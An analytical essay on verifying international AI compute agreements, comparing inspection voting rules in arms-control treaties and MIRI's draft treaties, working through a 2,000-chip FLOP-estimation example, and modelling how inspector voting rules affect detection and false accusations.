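The treaty text from the CTBTO (2023), the test-ban organisation, sets deadlines in hours for the early steps after a state requests an inspection. The Director-General must acknowledge the request within two hours, inform the accused state within six and inform every other party within 24. The accused state has 72 hours to explain itself after the Director-General asks. The council votes within 96 hours of receiving the request, and at least 30 of its 51 members must vote in favour, so the inspection does not happen if 22 members vote against, abstain or are absent.

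Thirty votes is a little easier to reach than the two thirds, or 34 votes, that the council needs for most other important decisions. The number was a political bargain between the United States and China, which had refused to accept a simple majority for inspections. The Acronym Institute's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997) describes the five recognised nuclear powers making such deals on verification in the last year of talks.

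Once at work, the inspectors send the council a progress report within 25 days of the approval, and the inspection continues unless a majority of all members votes within 72 hours to end it. A state that has lost the first vote therefore cannot end the inspection by persuading a few members to abstain. Negotiators on AI could copy this rule, and might accept a strict approval requirement for entering a suspected data centre if the inspectors could then stay until a majority voted to end the inspection.

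### North Korea refuses a special inspection

A government can also ignore the vote and refuse to let inspectors in. The IAEA's usual agreements give its inspectors routine access to declared nuclear sites. If the agency considers a state's information inadequate, it may ask for a "special inspection", including at undeclared locations, but the state must agree. If the state refuses, the Board of Governors can decide that access is essential and urgent and call on the state to provide it, but the Board cannot force entry.

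North Korea told the agency in 1992 that it had extracted about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation. Analysis of the inspectors' samples suggested that it had extracted plutonium several times. American satellite photographs also showed what looked like two hidden stores of nuclear waste at Yongbyon, and samples from them could have helped show how much plutonium North Korea had made.

In February 1993 the Director General, Hans Blix, asked for a special inspection of both sites. North Korea refused, saying they were military sites unconnected with its nuclear work. The Board looked at the photographs and, on 25 February, called on North Korea to admit the inspectors within a month. On 12 March North Korea announced it was leaving the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

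On 1 April the Board voted 28 to 2, with 4 abstentions, to declare that North Korea had broken its agreement with the agency and to report it to the UN Security Council. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June. A 1994 deal with the United States froze its plutonium production but put off the inspection, which never took place. North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

North Korea kept the inspectors out even though they had good evidence and the Board's support. The Board could easily establish that refusal, although it could not establish how much plutonium North Korea had. An AI agreement would benefit from the same approach, counting a refusal of access as a violation regardless of what the site contained. This would work only if the accused state could not veto the finding of a violation.

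### The 24-day procedure in the Iran deal

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran set a 24-day limit for resolving disputes over access. If the IAEA suspected undeclared nuclear activity at a site and Iran's explanations did not satisfy it, the agency could request access. Iran and the agency then had 14 days to agree on access or another way to settle the concern. If they failed, a Joint Commission had seven days to decide what Iran should do, either by consensus or by a vote of at least five of its eight members. Iran then had three days to comply.

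The commission's members were Iran, the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union. The American and European members could supply the five votes needed, so Iran could not block access even with Russian and Chinese support. After the United States left the deal in 2018, the European members had only four votes and would have needed Russia or China, so one member's departure was enough to make a block possible.

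The IAEA is not known to have taken a dispute through all 24 days. When Iran kept inspectors out of two sites in 2020, the agency went to its own Board, and Iran agreed to let them in only after several months. The deal has since broken down, and UN sanctions on Iran returned in 2025.

Critics of the procedure said that Iran could clean up a small site in 24 days. Its defenders replied that traces of uranium are very hard to remove. Neither argument fully applies to AI. Chips and power lines are difficult to remove quickly, but an operator can delete logs and model files in minutes. Some prohibited runs would also finish before inspectors arrived. Both of MIRI's drafts forbid training above 10^24 FLOP, a total that 1,000 H100 chips running at half their peak speed would reach in about 23 days.

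### Challenge inspections in MIRI's two drafts

MIRI's drafts are much faster on paper. Article X of the September 2025 version, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lets any party request a challenge inspection based on credible information about dangerous AI activity. Once the agency calls for the inspection, the host state has 24 hours to open the site. During that time, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Both the accuser and the accused must approve the inspectors, and each party's territory can face at most 20 challenge inspections a year. The November draft keeps all these terms.

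The September draft requires a majority of the 15-member council to start an inspection, while the November draft requires the consensus of the United States and China. The table shows what an accused state would need to block an inspection under these rules and the earlier ones. The last column assumes that the accused state sits on the deciding body.

| Rule | Votes required | Members needed to block | Others the accused state must win over |
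| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 31 of 41 to stop an inspection | 31 voting against | 31, because it cannot vote |
| Test ban (not in force) | 30 of 51 to start one | 22 withholding approval | 21 |
| Iran deal, as signed | 5 of 8 to decide on access | 4 withholding approval | 3 |
| MIRI, September 2025 | 8 of 15 to start one, if the majority is of all members | 8 withholding approval | 7 |
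| MIRI, November 2025 | 2 of 2 to start one | 1 withholding approval | None |

The September figure depends on how one reads the draft. Article X requires "a majority of the Executive Council", which suggests eight votes. But the general rule in *If Anyone Builds It* is a majority of those present and voting, so five members could block an inspection if only the quorum of ten attended. Six could prevent any vote by staying away. Counting absent members as present, or letting an inspection start automatically when the council lacks a quorum, would fix that.

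Under the November draft, the United States or China alone can block an inspection of its own territory. Either can also protect an ally, because a request from any other country needs both their votes. The limit of 20 inspections a year is higher than the three or seven that the Soviet and American governments argued over in 1963, but the two countries with the most advanced AI would be inspected only with their own consent.

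The 24-hour deadline does little to prevent delay, because it starts only when the council calls for the inspection, and the draft sets no deadline for that decision. The accused state can also cause delay by objecting to inspectors, since they must be mutually acceptable. MIRI proposes keeping lists of approved inspectors, which would solve this second problem if states had to object before any dispute arose and could not withdraw approval afterwards.

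The chemical weapons rule excludes the accuser and the accused from the vote. If the November council copied it and the United States accused China, nobody would be left to vote, so the inspection would always go ahead. Because the council has only two members, negotiators must choose automatic inspections, a veto for the accused, or a third party to decide. A yearly quota of inspections that each side could use without permission, as under START, would at least limit how often automatic inspections happened.

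### What national intelligence can do about a veto

The November draft addresses this through independent verification by the American and Chinese intelligence services. The technical body must pass everything it learns to both governments, unfiltered. Monitoring at declared data centres does not require a challenge inspection. The draft also bans interference with satellites and other remote monitoring, and it offers asylum to whistleblowers. If one government vetoed an inspection, the other would therefore still be watching the site.

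This should work fairly well for very large projects. The drafters think that intelligence services could probably find a data centre with around 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect that fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find. A cluster of 1,000 chips could pass the 10^24 limit in less than a month, so the veto would matter most for hidden sites of roughly that size. Satellites might show a building that uses a suspicious amount of power, but somebody would have to go inside to learn what the chips were doing.

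National evidence is also harder to use, because a government may not want to reveal how it got a recording or a document, and other countries may not believe a summary. The draft allows a party with credible evidence to act alone as a last resort, by sabotaging a project or even attacking a data centre. An inspection might show that the suspicion was wrong before anyone considered an attack, which is a strong reason not to let the suspected party refuse inspection.

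### Approving a training run before it starts

Challenge inspections are for suspected cheating. Developers would declare most runs, and both drafts require a report before any run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP begins. A lack of response has opposite effects under the two drafts.

*Article IV*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies in September, requires the developer's government to send the agency all the training code and an estimate of the FLOP, and to give agency staff supervised access to the data. The run may start if the agency does not reply within 30 days, so an overworked agency would approve runs by default. The agency can extend the period as often as it likes by giving notice that it needs more time, so it could hold up a run for a long time if it were determined to. The government can appeal to the Director-General or the council if the delay becomes excessive.

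The November draft requires inspectors representing the United States and China to be present at the data centre. Both must approve the run in writing before it starts. They check that the code uses only techniques on a list of approved methods, and either side can refuse or demand changes. They may not take data or storage devices away. The draft sets no deadline for their answer, so either side can block a run by not replying. A government could complain through the general disputes procedure, but the complaint would ultimately go to the same two countries.

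These rules would apply even to fairly small training runs. A French or Indian company that wanted to train a model with 7 billion parameters on two servers could need approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector. Either inspector might refuse because the code looked dangerous or because the company competed with one in the inspector's own country, and the draft does not require them to give a reason. The technical body could exempt safe activities such as medical research, but either the United States or China could veto the exemption. In September, exemptions needed the support of two thirds of the council, which would be ten votes if the fraction applies to all members.

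The drafters accept such drawbacks because they consider it far worse to let a dangerous run through than to block a harmless one. Given that belief, it makes sense to require both powers to approve a declared run. The same belief would favour a red-light rule for challenge inspections, but under the November draft either power can protect a hidden run on its own territory by refusing consent to an inspection.

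The veto can also undermine control of a run that both inspectors have approved. If monitoring reveals worrying capabilities, the technical body can order a pause until it considers the run safe. Since each council member can veto the body's decisions, the United States could apparently cancel a pause on an American run, and China a pause on a Chinese one. If pause orders stood for thirty days, as the Director-General's emergency changes to compute thresholds do, inspectors would have time to examine the model while the chips were stopped.

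## Turning evidence about a training run into a finding

Inspectors admitted to a data centre collect chip counts, meter readings and computer logs. None of these directly measures training, so the inspectors have to convert them into an estimate of the FLOP used. Two honest inspectors can reach estimates on opposite sides of the compute limit.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four questions: whether the operator did the work it declared, whether that work followed the rules, whether the known chips did anything else, and whether the operator has chips it never declared. An operator that wants to cheat will exploit the question inspectors are least able to answer, so the overall chance of catching a violation is roughly the chance of catching it on that question.

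### What each kind of evidence can establish

Declarations come first because they give inspectors something to test. Under Baker and colleagues' scheme, companies would declare their large clusters of AI chips and what they used them for, including the training code, the data and the finished model. The most sensitive material would stay inside a sealed computer that both sides trust. A declaration proves little on its own, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that self-reporting does not replace outside verification. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, says that enforcement of compute thresholds rests on self-reporting because no technical method of verifying training exists yet. It proposes cryptographic proofs that would let a developer show what it computed without revealing the model.

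A chip inventory sets an upper bound on what a site could have computed. Inspectors count the chips, then use security cameras to check that none leave. Scher and Thiergart think these checks could start immediately if governments allowed access (*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, 2024). They would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret data centres.

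Power records show when the chips were busy. A few standard electricity meters can cover a whole data centre, although measuring each chip separately might mean altering the servers. Estimating FLOP from power is much harder, because chips also use electricity to move data around and their efficiency changes with speed and temperature. Baker and colleagues report that a chip's utilisation, the share of its peak speed that it achieves, ranges from below 1% to around 90% depending on the task and the software.

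Network records help show what kind of work the chips were doing. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange corrections to its parameters, while chips that answer customers mostly send out text. A network tap, a device that copies the traffic between chips, could record this traffic for analysis. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes running the taps all the time and analyzing the recordings separately, on a computer with no outside connection. Nobody has yet built and tested taps that two rival governments would both trust.

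Repeated computation tests whether the declared work took place. The operator keeps records of its work and gives inspectors a cryptographic fingerprint of each one. The fingerprint doesn't reveal what the record contains, but it would no longer match if anyone changed the record. Inspectors later choose records at random and rerun that work. If 1% of the records are false, checking only 300 of them gives a 95% chance of catching at least one. The method needs a computer that both sides trust, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". It also doesn't cover work that the operator left out of its records.

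On-site inspection supports all of these methods. Inspectors can look for signs of tampering and check that the meters cover the whole power supply. Baker and colleagues suggest copying the IAEA's practice of reading instruments on the premises while the owner watches, so that sensitive data need not leave the site.

National intelligence and whistleblowers are the main hope of learning about undeclared chips. Large AI projects involve hundreds of employees, any of whom might report a violation. Because a government could watch those employees, Baker and colleagues propose that relevant staff regularly visit an office controlled by the inspectors, all for the same length of time, so that a whistleblower does not stand out. They also propose paying rewards only for allegations that somebody else can confirm. How well this works depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal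 they are.

The methods that rely on people are the closest to ready. Baker and colleagues think these methods could give some assurance with little preparation, whereas a determined state could probably get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart expected most of the approaches they surveyed to need years of work. Harack and colleagues are a little more hopeful. They think many agreements could be verified without speculative technology, though others would need major investment. In late November 2026 Shih and colleagues still called for more research and testing before governments settle on anything.

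Some of that testing is under way. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a testbed of H100 servers and a government-funded team that tries to defeat the checks. An article in Lawfare argues that confidential computing, a chip feature that hides data even from the machine's owner, is good enough to start with. OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic have already piloted an approach that uses it. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could protect their secrets from a well-resourced government, the most important opponent in a treaty.

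### A site with 2,000 chips

Suppose inspectors visit a site with 2,000 H100 chips, each with a peak speed of 990 trillion operations a second. The meters show that the chips were busy for 30 days, or 2,592,000 seconds. The most they could have computed is

2,000 × 990 × 10^12 × 2,592,000 ≈ 5.1 × 10^24 FLOP

The limit is 10^24 FLOP, as in the November draft by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025). If the chips trained a model at 40% utilisation, the run used about 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, about twice the limit. At 15%, it used about 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP and was lawful. The run broke the limit if average utilisation during training exceeded about 19.5%.

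The operator declares a model with 20 billion parameters, trained on 6.4 trillion tokens. The usual formula, 6 × parameters × tokens, gives 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP, which is under the limit. Inspectors rerun samples of the training and confirm that it took place.

Two inspectors, P and Q, review the same file. P knows that a competent team can reach 40% utilisation on these chips. At that speed, the declared run would have taken 11 days. That leaves 19 days unexplained, enough for another 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so P concludes that the site probably trained a second model in secret.

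Q has the operator's code run on some of the same servers and finds that it reaches only 15%. At that speed the declared run takes the full 30 days, so no time is unaccounted for. P objects that an operator with something to hide could hand over slow code. Q replies that inexperienced teams often write slow code.

P's approach resembles one that Baker and colleagues describe, in which inspectors assume that the operator used its chips efficiently. This assumption makes it hard for an operator to hide a second run by claiming poor engineering, but an honest operator with poor engineers will fail the test. Baker and colleagues suggest using a realistic estimate of efficiency and giving inefficient operators technical help. They acknowledge that this help would transfer technology, which neither the United States nor China would want to do for the other.

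Another of their methods would be more useful here. The inspectors could run the slow code for a while and compare its minute-by-minute power use with the site's records. A good match would weaken P's case considerably, although Baker and colleagues warn that nobody has established how easily an operator could fake the pattern.

### Disputes over facts, method, inference and meaning

More evidence would help P and Q, but it does not help with every dispute. It depends on what the inspectors disagree about.

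Some disputes are over facts. For example, the operator might claim that 500 of the chips were switched off for repairs all month, which would cut the ceiling to 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Records for each server should show whether the chips were off. More evidence can usually settle a dispute like this, provided the inspectors get it before somebody deletes it.

Disputes over method concern how to turn agreed measurements into a FLOP figure. P assumes the chips were used efficiently, while Q relies on a test of the code. They might also disagree about the chips' peak speed, since an H100 can do about twice as many operations a second with 8-bit numbers as with the 16-bit numbers behind the 990 trillion figure. Using the 8-bit speed would double the ceiling and halve the critical utilisation to just under 10%. Test runs at sites where everyone knows the true figure can show which method is more accurate.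 The parties should then write that method into the agreement before anyone is accused, because afterwards each government will prefer whichever method clears its own side.

In a dispute over inference, the inspectors accept the same measurements and method but draw different conclusions. Suppose inspector P initially thought a secret run was as likely as not, while inspector Q, who has visited the operator before, put the chance at one in ten. Both think the evidence is four times as likely if there was a secret run as if there was not. P should now be 80% sure of a secret run, and Q only 31%. Neither has made a mistake in reasoning. Further evidence will bring them together if a secret run would leave different traces from slow code, the innocent explanation, but sometimes those traces no longer exist.

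Inspectors can also agree about everything that happened and still dispute what the rule means. To save memory, training software often throws away intermediate results and recalculates them later. If the operator's software did this throughout, it performed about eight operations per parameter per token instead of six, and the total rises from 7.7 × 10^23 to 1.02 × 10^24 FLOP. The declared run is then just over the limit if the rule counts repeated operations, and lawful otherwise.

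The spare 19 days could raise a similar question. Suppose the operator admits it spent them using an older model to write practice problems for the new one. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, points out that the computing used to run models may become part of a more complex training programme inside the laboratory. The agreement has to specify whether that work counts towards the limit. If the agreement doesn't, meter readings can't settle the question, and somebody with authority to interpret the agreement has to decide.

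Shih and colleagues examine how to turn broad goals for AI into concrete claims that inspectors can check. If negotiators did this work before signing an agreement, they would avoid some arguments about what its terms mean, but probably not all, because developers keep inventing new ways to train models.

Disputes about evidence and disputes about the rule are easy to confuse, and an accused government may add to the confusion by arguing about instruments when it really objects to the rule. One practical test is to ask both inspectors what further evidence would change their minds. If neither can think of any, they are probably arguing about the rule.

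### How sure the inspectors have to be

P is 80% sure that the run was oversized and Q is 31% sure, but neither estimate can become a finding until the agreement sets a standard of proof, which is the level of confidence a finding requires. If the standard is "more likely than not", P would report an oversized run and Q would not. If it is 90%, a figure that Baker and colleagues use as an example, neither would.

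The right standard depends on which mistake is worse. Let p be the probability of a violation, M the cost of missing a real one and F the cost of a false accusation. It makes sense to accuse when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which is the same as

p > F / (F + M)

If missing a violation and making a false accusation are equally bad, the standard of proof is 50%. If missing a violation is nine times as bad, the standard falls to 10%, and if a false accusation is nine times as bad, it rises to 90%. The drafters at MIRI think that one missed run could be catastrophic, so they should want a low standard, while a country whose companies expect many inspections will want a high one.

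An agreement can avoid part of the problem by setting different standards of evidence for different responses. Baker and colleagues list possible responses to ambiguous evidence in order of severity: asking for clarification, investigating the site more closely, using more intrusive checks, ordering chips to be switched off during the inquiry, and imposing a partial penalty. Q's 31% is ample reason to ask questions and probably to investigate further, but it would be a poor reason to impose sanctions.

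The standard also has to cover findings that no violation occurred. Harack and colleagues discuss why these are harder to prove. One genuine log of a secret run can prove a violation, but proving that there was no secret run requires accounting for nearly everything the chips did. A report of "no evidence of violation" may only mean that the inspectors did not search thoroughly.

Suppose inspectors start out believing there is a 20% chance of a violation, and then find nothing. If their checks would have caught nine in ten violations, their estimate should fall to about 2%. If the checks would have caught only one in ten, it should fall only to about 18%. In both cases the inspectors could truthfully report that they found no evidence of a violation, but only in the first would they have strong evidence that there was none. A finding should therefore state how large a hidden training run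 the checks could have detected, and how reliably.

The IAEA already makes a similar distinction. For a country with only the usual safeguards agreement, it concludes each year that declared nuclear material remained in peaceful use. It extends that conclusion to all the country's nuclear material only if the country has also accepted wider access under an Additional Protocol and the agency has found no sign of undeclared material or activities.

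### Wording the finding

The inspectorate could choose from several forms of words for the 2,000-chip site.

| Wording | What the inspectors are claiming | Does it fit the example? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compliant | They have accounted for nearly all the computing, and training stayed within the limit | Only if they accept that slow code explains the 19 days |
| Violation | Training exceeded the limit, and the agreement forbids what the operator did | Only with good evidence of a second run, or a ruling that repeated operations count |
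| Inconclusive | The evidence does not meet the standard for either answer | Yes, at a 90% standard |
| Access refused | They asked for something they were entitled to and did not get it | Only if the operator had refused to hand over its code |
| Graded confidence | A stated event happened, with a stated probability or level of confidence | Yes, with P at 80% and Q at 31% |

"Violation" belongs in the council's determination. Inspectors can simply write that training probably exceeded 10^24 FLOP and explain how they counted.

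A finding of "inconclusive" is truthful, but it omits how likely the inspectors think a violation is, which could be 10% at one site and 80% at another. A state could also receive a series of inconclusive findings, each for a different site, with little consequence. Baker and colleagues suggest partial penalties to discourage states from building up a serious violation out of several ambiguous ones.

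"Access refused" is the easiest finding to defend, as North Korea's refusal showed. It should be separate from "inconclusive", or a state could turn a damaging finding into a vague one by refusing access. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement can count a refusal as a violation in itself and also presume that the state is hiding something worse.

Graded confidence gives the council the most information, but governments interpret words such as "moderate" differently. Numbers are clearer, although they can look more exact than they are. In the example, a useful finding would report that 2,000 chips were busy for 30 days, that the declared run accounts for 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP, that up to 1.3 × 10^24 more is unexplained if the chips could have trained at 40% utilization, and that the operator's code reached 15% when tested. A council member could then see that the case depends on whether slow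 code explains the missing time. The inspectorate would also need a rule for combining P's and Q's judgments and a place to publish any dissent.

### Evaluating a country as a whole

Evidence from outside the site might settle the question. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) explains that the IAEA routinely judges a country's whole nuclear programme rather than each building alone. About once a year, analysts compare the state's reports, the agency's inspection findings, and other information such as news reports, scientific papers and tips from other governments, and look for contradictions.

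Much of this work is clerical. Each facility counts its nuclear material and sends the agency an itemised list. The agency compares successive lists with its inspectors' measurements to check whether any material is missing. Its software also searches public sources for nuclear news and updates the collection twice a day, and the analyst responsible for each country confirms or discards the results.

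Krawec looked for AI equivalents of 24 of the agency's tools. She rates a public database on AI development as highly feasible, because independent researchers could build it without permission from states or companies. It would collect model releases, research papers, patents and shipping data on chips. Voluntary reports by developers on matters such as computing use and known incidents get a medium rating, because companies already publish some safety information but could stop. Itemised lists of the hardware in each data centre get a low rating, because no international body has the power to demand them.

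In the 2,000-chip case, such a database might show that the operator's engineers had published a method that runs much faster than the code they gave the inspectors, which would support P. If their earlier models had all trained at about 15%, that would support Q. Neither fact would prove much alone, but either would be hard for the operator to arrange after the accusation.

The comparison with nuclear material has a limit. Inspectors may find hidden plutonium years later, and they can recount chips, but the computing those chips did last month is gone unless somebody recorded it. Annual reviews would therefore depend on meters and logs that had been running all year.

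Looking at the whole country also gives analysts more room for judgment. When the IAEA extended its use of this approach in the early 2010s, Russia and some other states complained that it could make the agency subjective and dependent on intelligence from their rivals. An AI body could answer these complaints by publishing the questions it asks about every country and saying which conclusions would hold without that intelligence.

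### Checking that chips only run existing models

An agreement could also reduce disputes by changing what inspectors have to verify. It could forbid all training on certain chips and allow those chips to run only existing models from an approved list. *Notes on software based compute usage verification* examines whether an owner could prove cryptographically that its chips were doing little besides a permitted computation.

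Such a check can be fairly simple. The operator records each question and answer. Inspectors pick some at random, put the same questions to the approved model on a trusted computer and compare the answers. They do not have to guess how efficiently anyone trained, because no training is allowed.

Honest answers may not match, because rounding errors depend on the order in which a chip adds numbers. Baker and colleagues found six such obstacles to repeating a model's work exactly and think fairly straightforward methods can remove each one. The parties would have to adopt those methods first, or they would argue about how close a match has to be.

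Matching answers still do not show what the chips did between questions, so P could again ask about missing time. One way to make spare time less useful, suggested by Scher and Thiergart, is to divide the chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. At 10 megabytes a second, text is still quick to send, but one full set of corrections for a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, would take 28 hours. Large training runs normally exchange corrections thousands of times.

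A group of 128 H100s could still train a model by itself. At 40% utilisation it would perform about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP in 30 days, so it would take seven to eight months to reach the 10^24 limit. That gives inspectors much more time than they have with 2,000 connected chips, which pass the limit in 15 days at the same utilisation. Developers may find ways to train with less communication, and the parties would then have to review the speed limit.

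A rule of this kind should cause fewer disputes than a FLOP limit, especially over method, because there is no total near a threshold to argue about and a failed match is fairly strong evidence that something is wrong. It suits an agreement meant to stop training on most chips, but not one that allows moderate training runs, because companies would need other chips for lawful training and inspectors would have to count FLOP on those.

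The rule does not help if the approved model is already dangerous, a problem that *Notes on software based compute usage verification* sets aside to concentrate on the cryptography. It also does not stop an approved model from producing training data for a new one elsewhere. Baker and colleagues therefore consider the distinction between training and running a model too coarse for most of the rules they want to verify. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* similarly criticizes both approaches, arguing that neither total training FLOP nor the share of computing spent on training reveals much about whether a developer is obeying the rules.

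Somebody would also have to approve the models. The United States and China might agree about which model a set of chips was running but disagree about whether it belonged on the list of approved models.

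## Choosing the voting rule

When inspectors read the same file differently, as P and Q did at the site with 2,000 chips, they need a rule for combining their judgments into one finding. The council that acts on the finding also needs a voting rule. Negotiators usually ask who could outvote whom under each rule, which is sensible, but they can also work out how often each rule would produce a wrong answer.

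### Three honest inspectors

Three inspectors vote on whether a training run exceeded the limit. Assume that each is right 80% of the time, whether or not the run was lawful, and that their mistakes are independent, so one inspector's error makes another's no more likely. If the run did exceed the limit, the chance that all three say so is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51.2%

and the chance that exactly two say so is

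3 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 38.4%

because any one of the three could be the one who gets it wrong. Under a unanimity rule the body therefore detects 51.2% of violations. Under majority rule, which needs only two votes, it detects 89.6%.

Each of the three inspectors has an 80% chance of reporting a real violation and a 20% chance of wrongly reporting one when the run is lawful. If their errors are independent, all three wrongly report a violation in 0.8% of lawful runs, and at least two do so in 10.4%. Requiring unanimity rather than a majority therefore cuts false accusations by a factor of 13, but it misses nearly half of violations.

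How much an accusation should be trusted also depends on how common violations are. Suppose inspectors check 10,000 runs, and 1% of them broke the limit.

| Rule | Violations detected, out of 100 | Lawful runs accused, out of 9,900 | Share of accusations that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One inspector alone | 80 | 1,980 | 4% |
| Majority of three | 90 | 1,030 | 8% |
| Unanimity of three | 51 | 79 | 39% |

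When a body checks every declared run, even a unanimous accusation is more likely to be wrong than right, because lawful runs are so much more common than unlawful ones that a small error rate produces many false alarms. The body should treat a vote against a run as a reason to look again. An accusation is more reliable at a site that inspectors already had grounds to suspect. If one in five such sites has broken the limit, a majority accusation is right 68% of the time and a unanimous one 94%.

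### Members who have already decided

Some members, called partisans here, will vote the same way whatever the inspectors find. In the next table, the honest members stay at 80% and partisans replace the others.

| Members | Majority: violations detected | Majority: lawful runs accused | Unanimity: violations detected | Unanimity: lawful runs accused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three honest | 89.6% | 10.4% | 51.2% | 0.8% |
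| Two honest, one never votes for a violation | 64% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Two honest, one always votes for a violation | 96% | 36% | 64% | 4% |
| One honest, two partisans on opposite sides | 80% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| One honest, two always vote for a violation | 100% | 100% | 80% | 20% |

A unanimity rule is useless if even one member is a loyal ally of the inspected party. On a three-member body, majority rule still works fairly well in that case, since the two honest members can find a violation if they agree. If two members are partisans on opposite sides, the third decides alone, as India often did on the Indochina truce commissions, and the body is as accurate as that member. Majority rule fails completely when two members are partisans on the same side, because two enemies of the inspected party can condemn it whatever it did, and two allies can block every finding against it.

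A large council can still miss most violations if some of its members vote as a bloc. Suppose a council has fifteen members, the number in MIRI's September draft, and honest members judge independently and are right 80% of the time. If all fifteen are honest, a two-thirds rule, which requires ten votes, would detect 94% of violations. If five members form a bloc that never votes for a violation, the other ten must all agree, and the council would detect only 11%. With the same bloc, a simple majority rule, which requires eight votes, would detect 68%.

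### Condorcet's jury theorem

A larger body ought to do better if none of its members are partisan. If five inspectors judge independently and each is right 80% of the time, the majority is right 94.2% of the time. With fifteen inspectors, this rises to 99.6%. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the general result in 1785. If members judge independently and each has the same better-than-even chance of being right, the probability that the majority is right rises with the number of members (using odd numbers to avoid ties) and approaches certainty.

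A larger body is less accurate than a smaller one if its members are usually wrong, perhaps because an operator has learned to fool them. If each member is right only 40% of the time, a majority vote of three members is right 35% of the time, and a majority vote of fifteen is right 21% of the time. Unequal skill can also make a larger body worse. If two members who are right 60% of the time join an expert who is right 80% of the time, the majority is right only 74% of the time.

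Independence is the hardest condition to meet. Inspectors who never speak to one another can still make the same mistake for the same reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* lists shared evidence, methods and working conditions as common causes of such mistakes. In a data centre, the obvious common cause is the log that all the inspectors read.

In the extreme case where every error comes from the log, all three inspectors are right or wrong together. Under any voting rule, they detect 80% of violations and accuse 20% of lawful operators, just as one inspector would.

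A milder case is more realistic. Suppose the log misleads everyone 10% of the time, and each inspector reads a sound log correctly eight times in nine. Each inspector is still right 80% of the time, since 0.9 × 8/9 = 0.8. The majority's accuracy falls only slightly, from 89.6% to 86.9%. The effect on unanimity is much larger. Its false accusation rate rises from 0.8% to 10.1%, because one bad log can mislead all three inspectors. If 1% of checked runs are violations, a unanimous accusation is now right about 6% of the time, down from 39%. Adding inspectors helps only up to a point, since no majority can be right in the 10% of cases where the log misleads everyone.

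Theorists have tried to preserve Condorcet's result by treating the shared evidence as given. Inspectors who read the same log may well make independent errors in reading it. But the theorem also requires each inspector to be more likely right than wrong, and this condition fails when the log is misleading. A later version of the theorem, by Dietrich and Spiekermann, requires only that helpful evidence be at least as common as equally misleading evidence. In this version, larger groups are still more accurate, but the quality of the evidence limits how accurate they can become.

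An inspectorate should therefore give its inspectors different evidence if it wants to learn more from three of them than from one. One could work from the power meters, another from recorded network traffic, and a third could rerun samples of the training. Different evidence also helps if the body averages the inspectors' FLOP estimates, because independent errors tend to cancel. If every inspector assumes 40% utilisation and the true figure was 15%, the average will be wrong too.

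Discussion makes inspectors less independent but usually better informed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says it should improve individual judgment on balance, although groups sometimes share misleading evidence or follow a bad leader. Inspectors could get much of the benefits of both independence and discussion by writing down their own estimates before they meet, then discussing them and voting.

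### Honest members who vote against their own evidence

The arithmetic so far assumes that honest inspectors vote according to their own evidence. In *Convicting the Innocent*, Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) modelled a jury whose members all want the right verdict but still have a reason to vote against their own evidence.

Under unanimity, one inspector's vote changes the result only if both colleagues vote for a violation, since otherwise the motion fails anyway. An inspector whose own evidence suggests a lawful run can therefore reason that the vote matters only when two competent colleagues have evidence of a violation. If inspectors are right 80% of the time, each piece of evidence multiplies or divides the odds of a violation by four. If the odds start even, two pieces of evidence for a violation and one against make them four to one, or an 80% chance. The inspector should apparently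 vote to accuse despite their own evidence.

If everybody always did this, the votes would carry no information and there would be no reason to trust them. The model settles in between, where an inspector with contrary evidence votes for a violation some of the time. Call that probability s. A colleague then votes for a violation with probability 0.8 + 0.2s if there was one and 0.2 + 0.8s if there was not. If inspectors accuse whenever a violation is more likely than not, the balance comes where

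0.2 × (0.8 + 0.2s)² = 0.8 × (0.2 + 0.8s)²

which gives s = 2/7. The three inspectors now accuse (3/7)³, or 7.9%, of lawful operators, nearly ten times the 0.8% that honest voting would produce. They detect 63% of violations. With fifteen members, each vote against one's own evidence seems safer still, and unanimous false accusations rise to 14.2%. A simple majority of the same fifteen would make that mistake in 0.4% of cases, because under majority rule a member's vote matters when the others are evenly split, and there one's own evidence is the best guide.

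So a unanimity rule, which negotiators might adopt to protect the innocent, can lead to more of them being convicted. A related result, which *Feddersen and Pesendorfer meet Ellsberg* calls the Jury Paradox, is that the chance of a unanimous false conviction does not fall to zero as the jury grows.

The effect depends on how suspicious the case was at the start. In routine checks where 1% of runs are violations, two pieces of evidence for a violation and one against leave only a 4% chance that one occurred, so an inspector would need a very low standard of proof to vote for a violation. Inspectors are most tempted to do so at sites that somebody has already accused.

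*An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) found strategic voting in the laboratory. Groups of three or six decided by majority or unanimity, with and without discussion beforehand. Under unanimity, a large fraction of participants voted for the equivalent of conviction even though their private information pointed to innocence. The model of strategic voting explained these individual votes well but predicted the groups' decisions less accurately.

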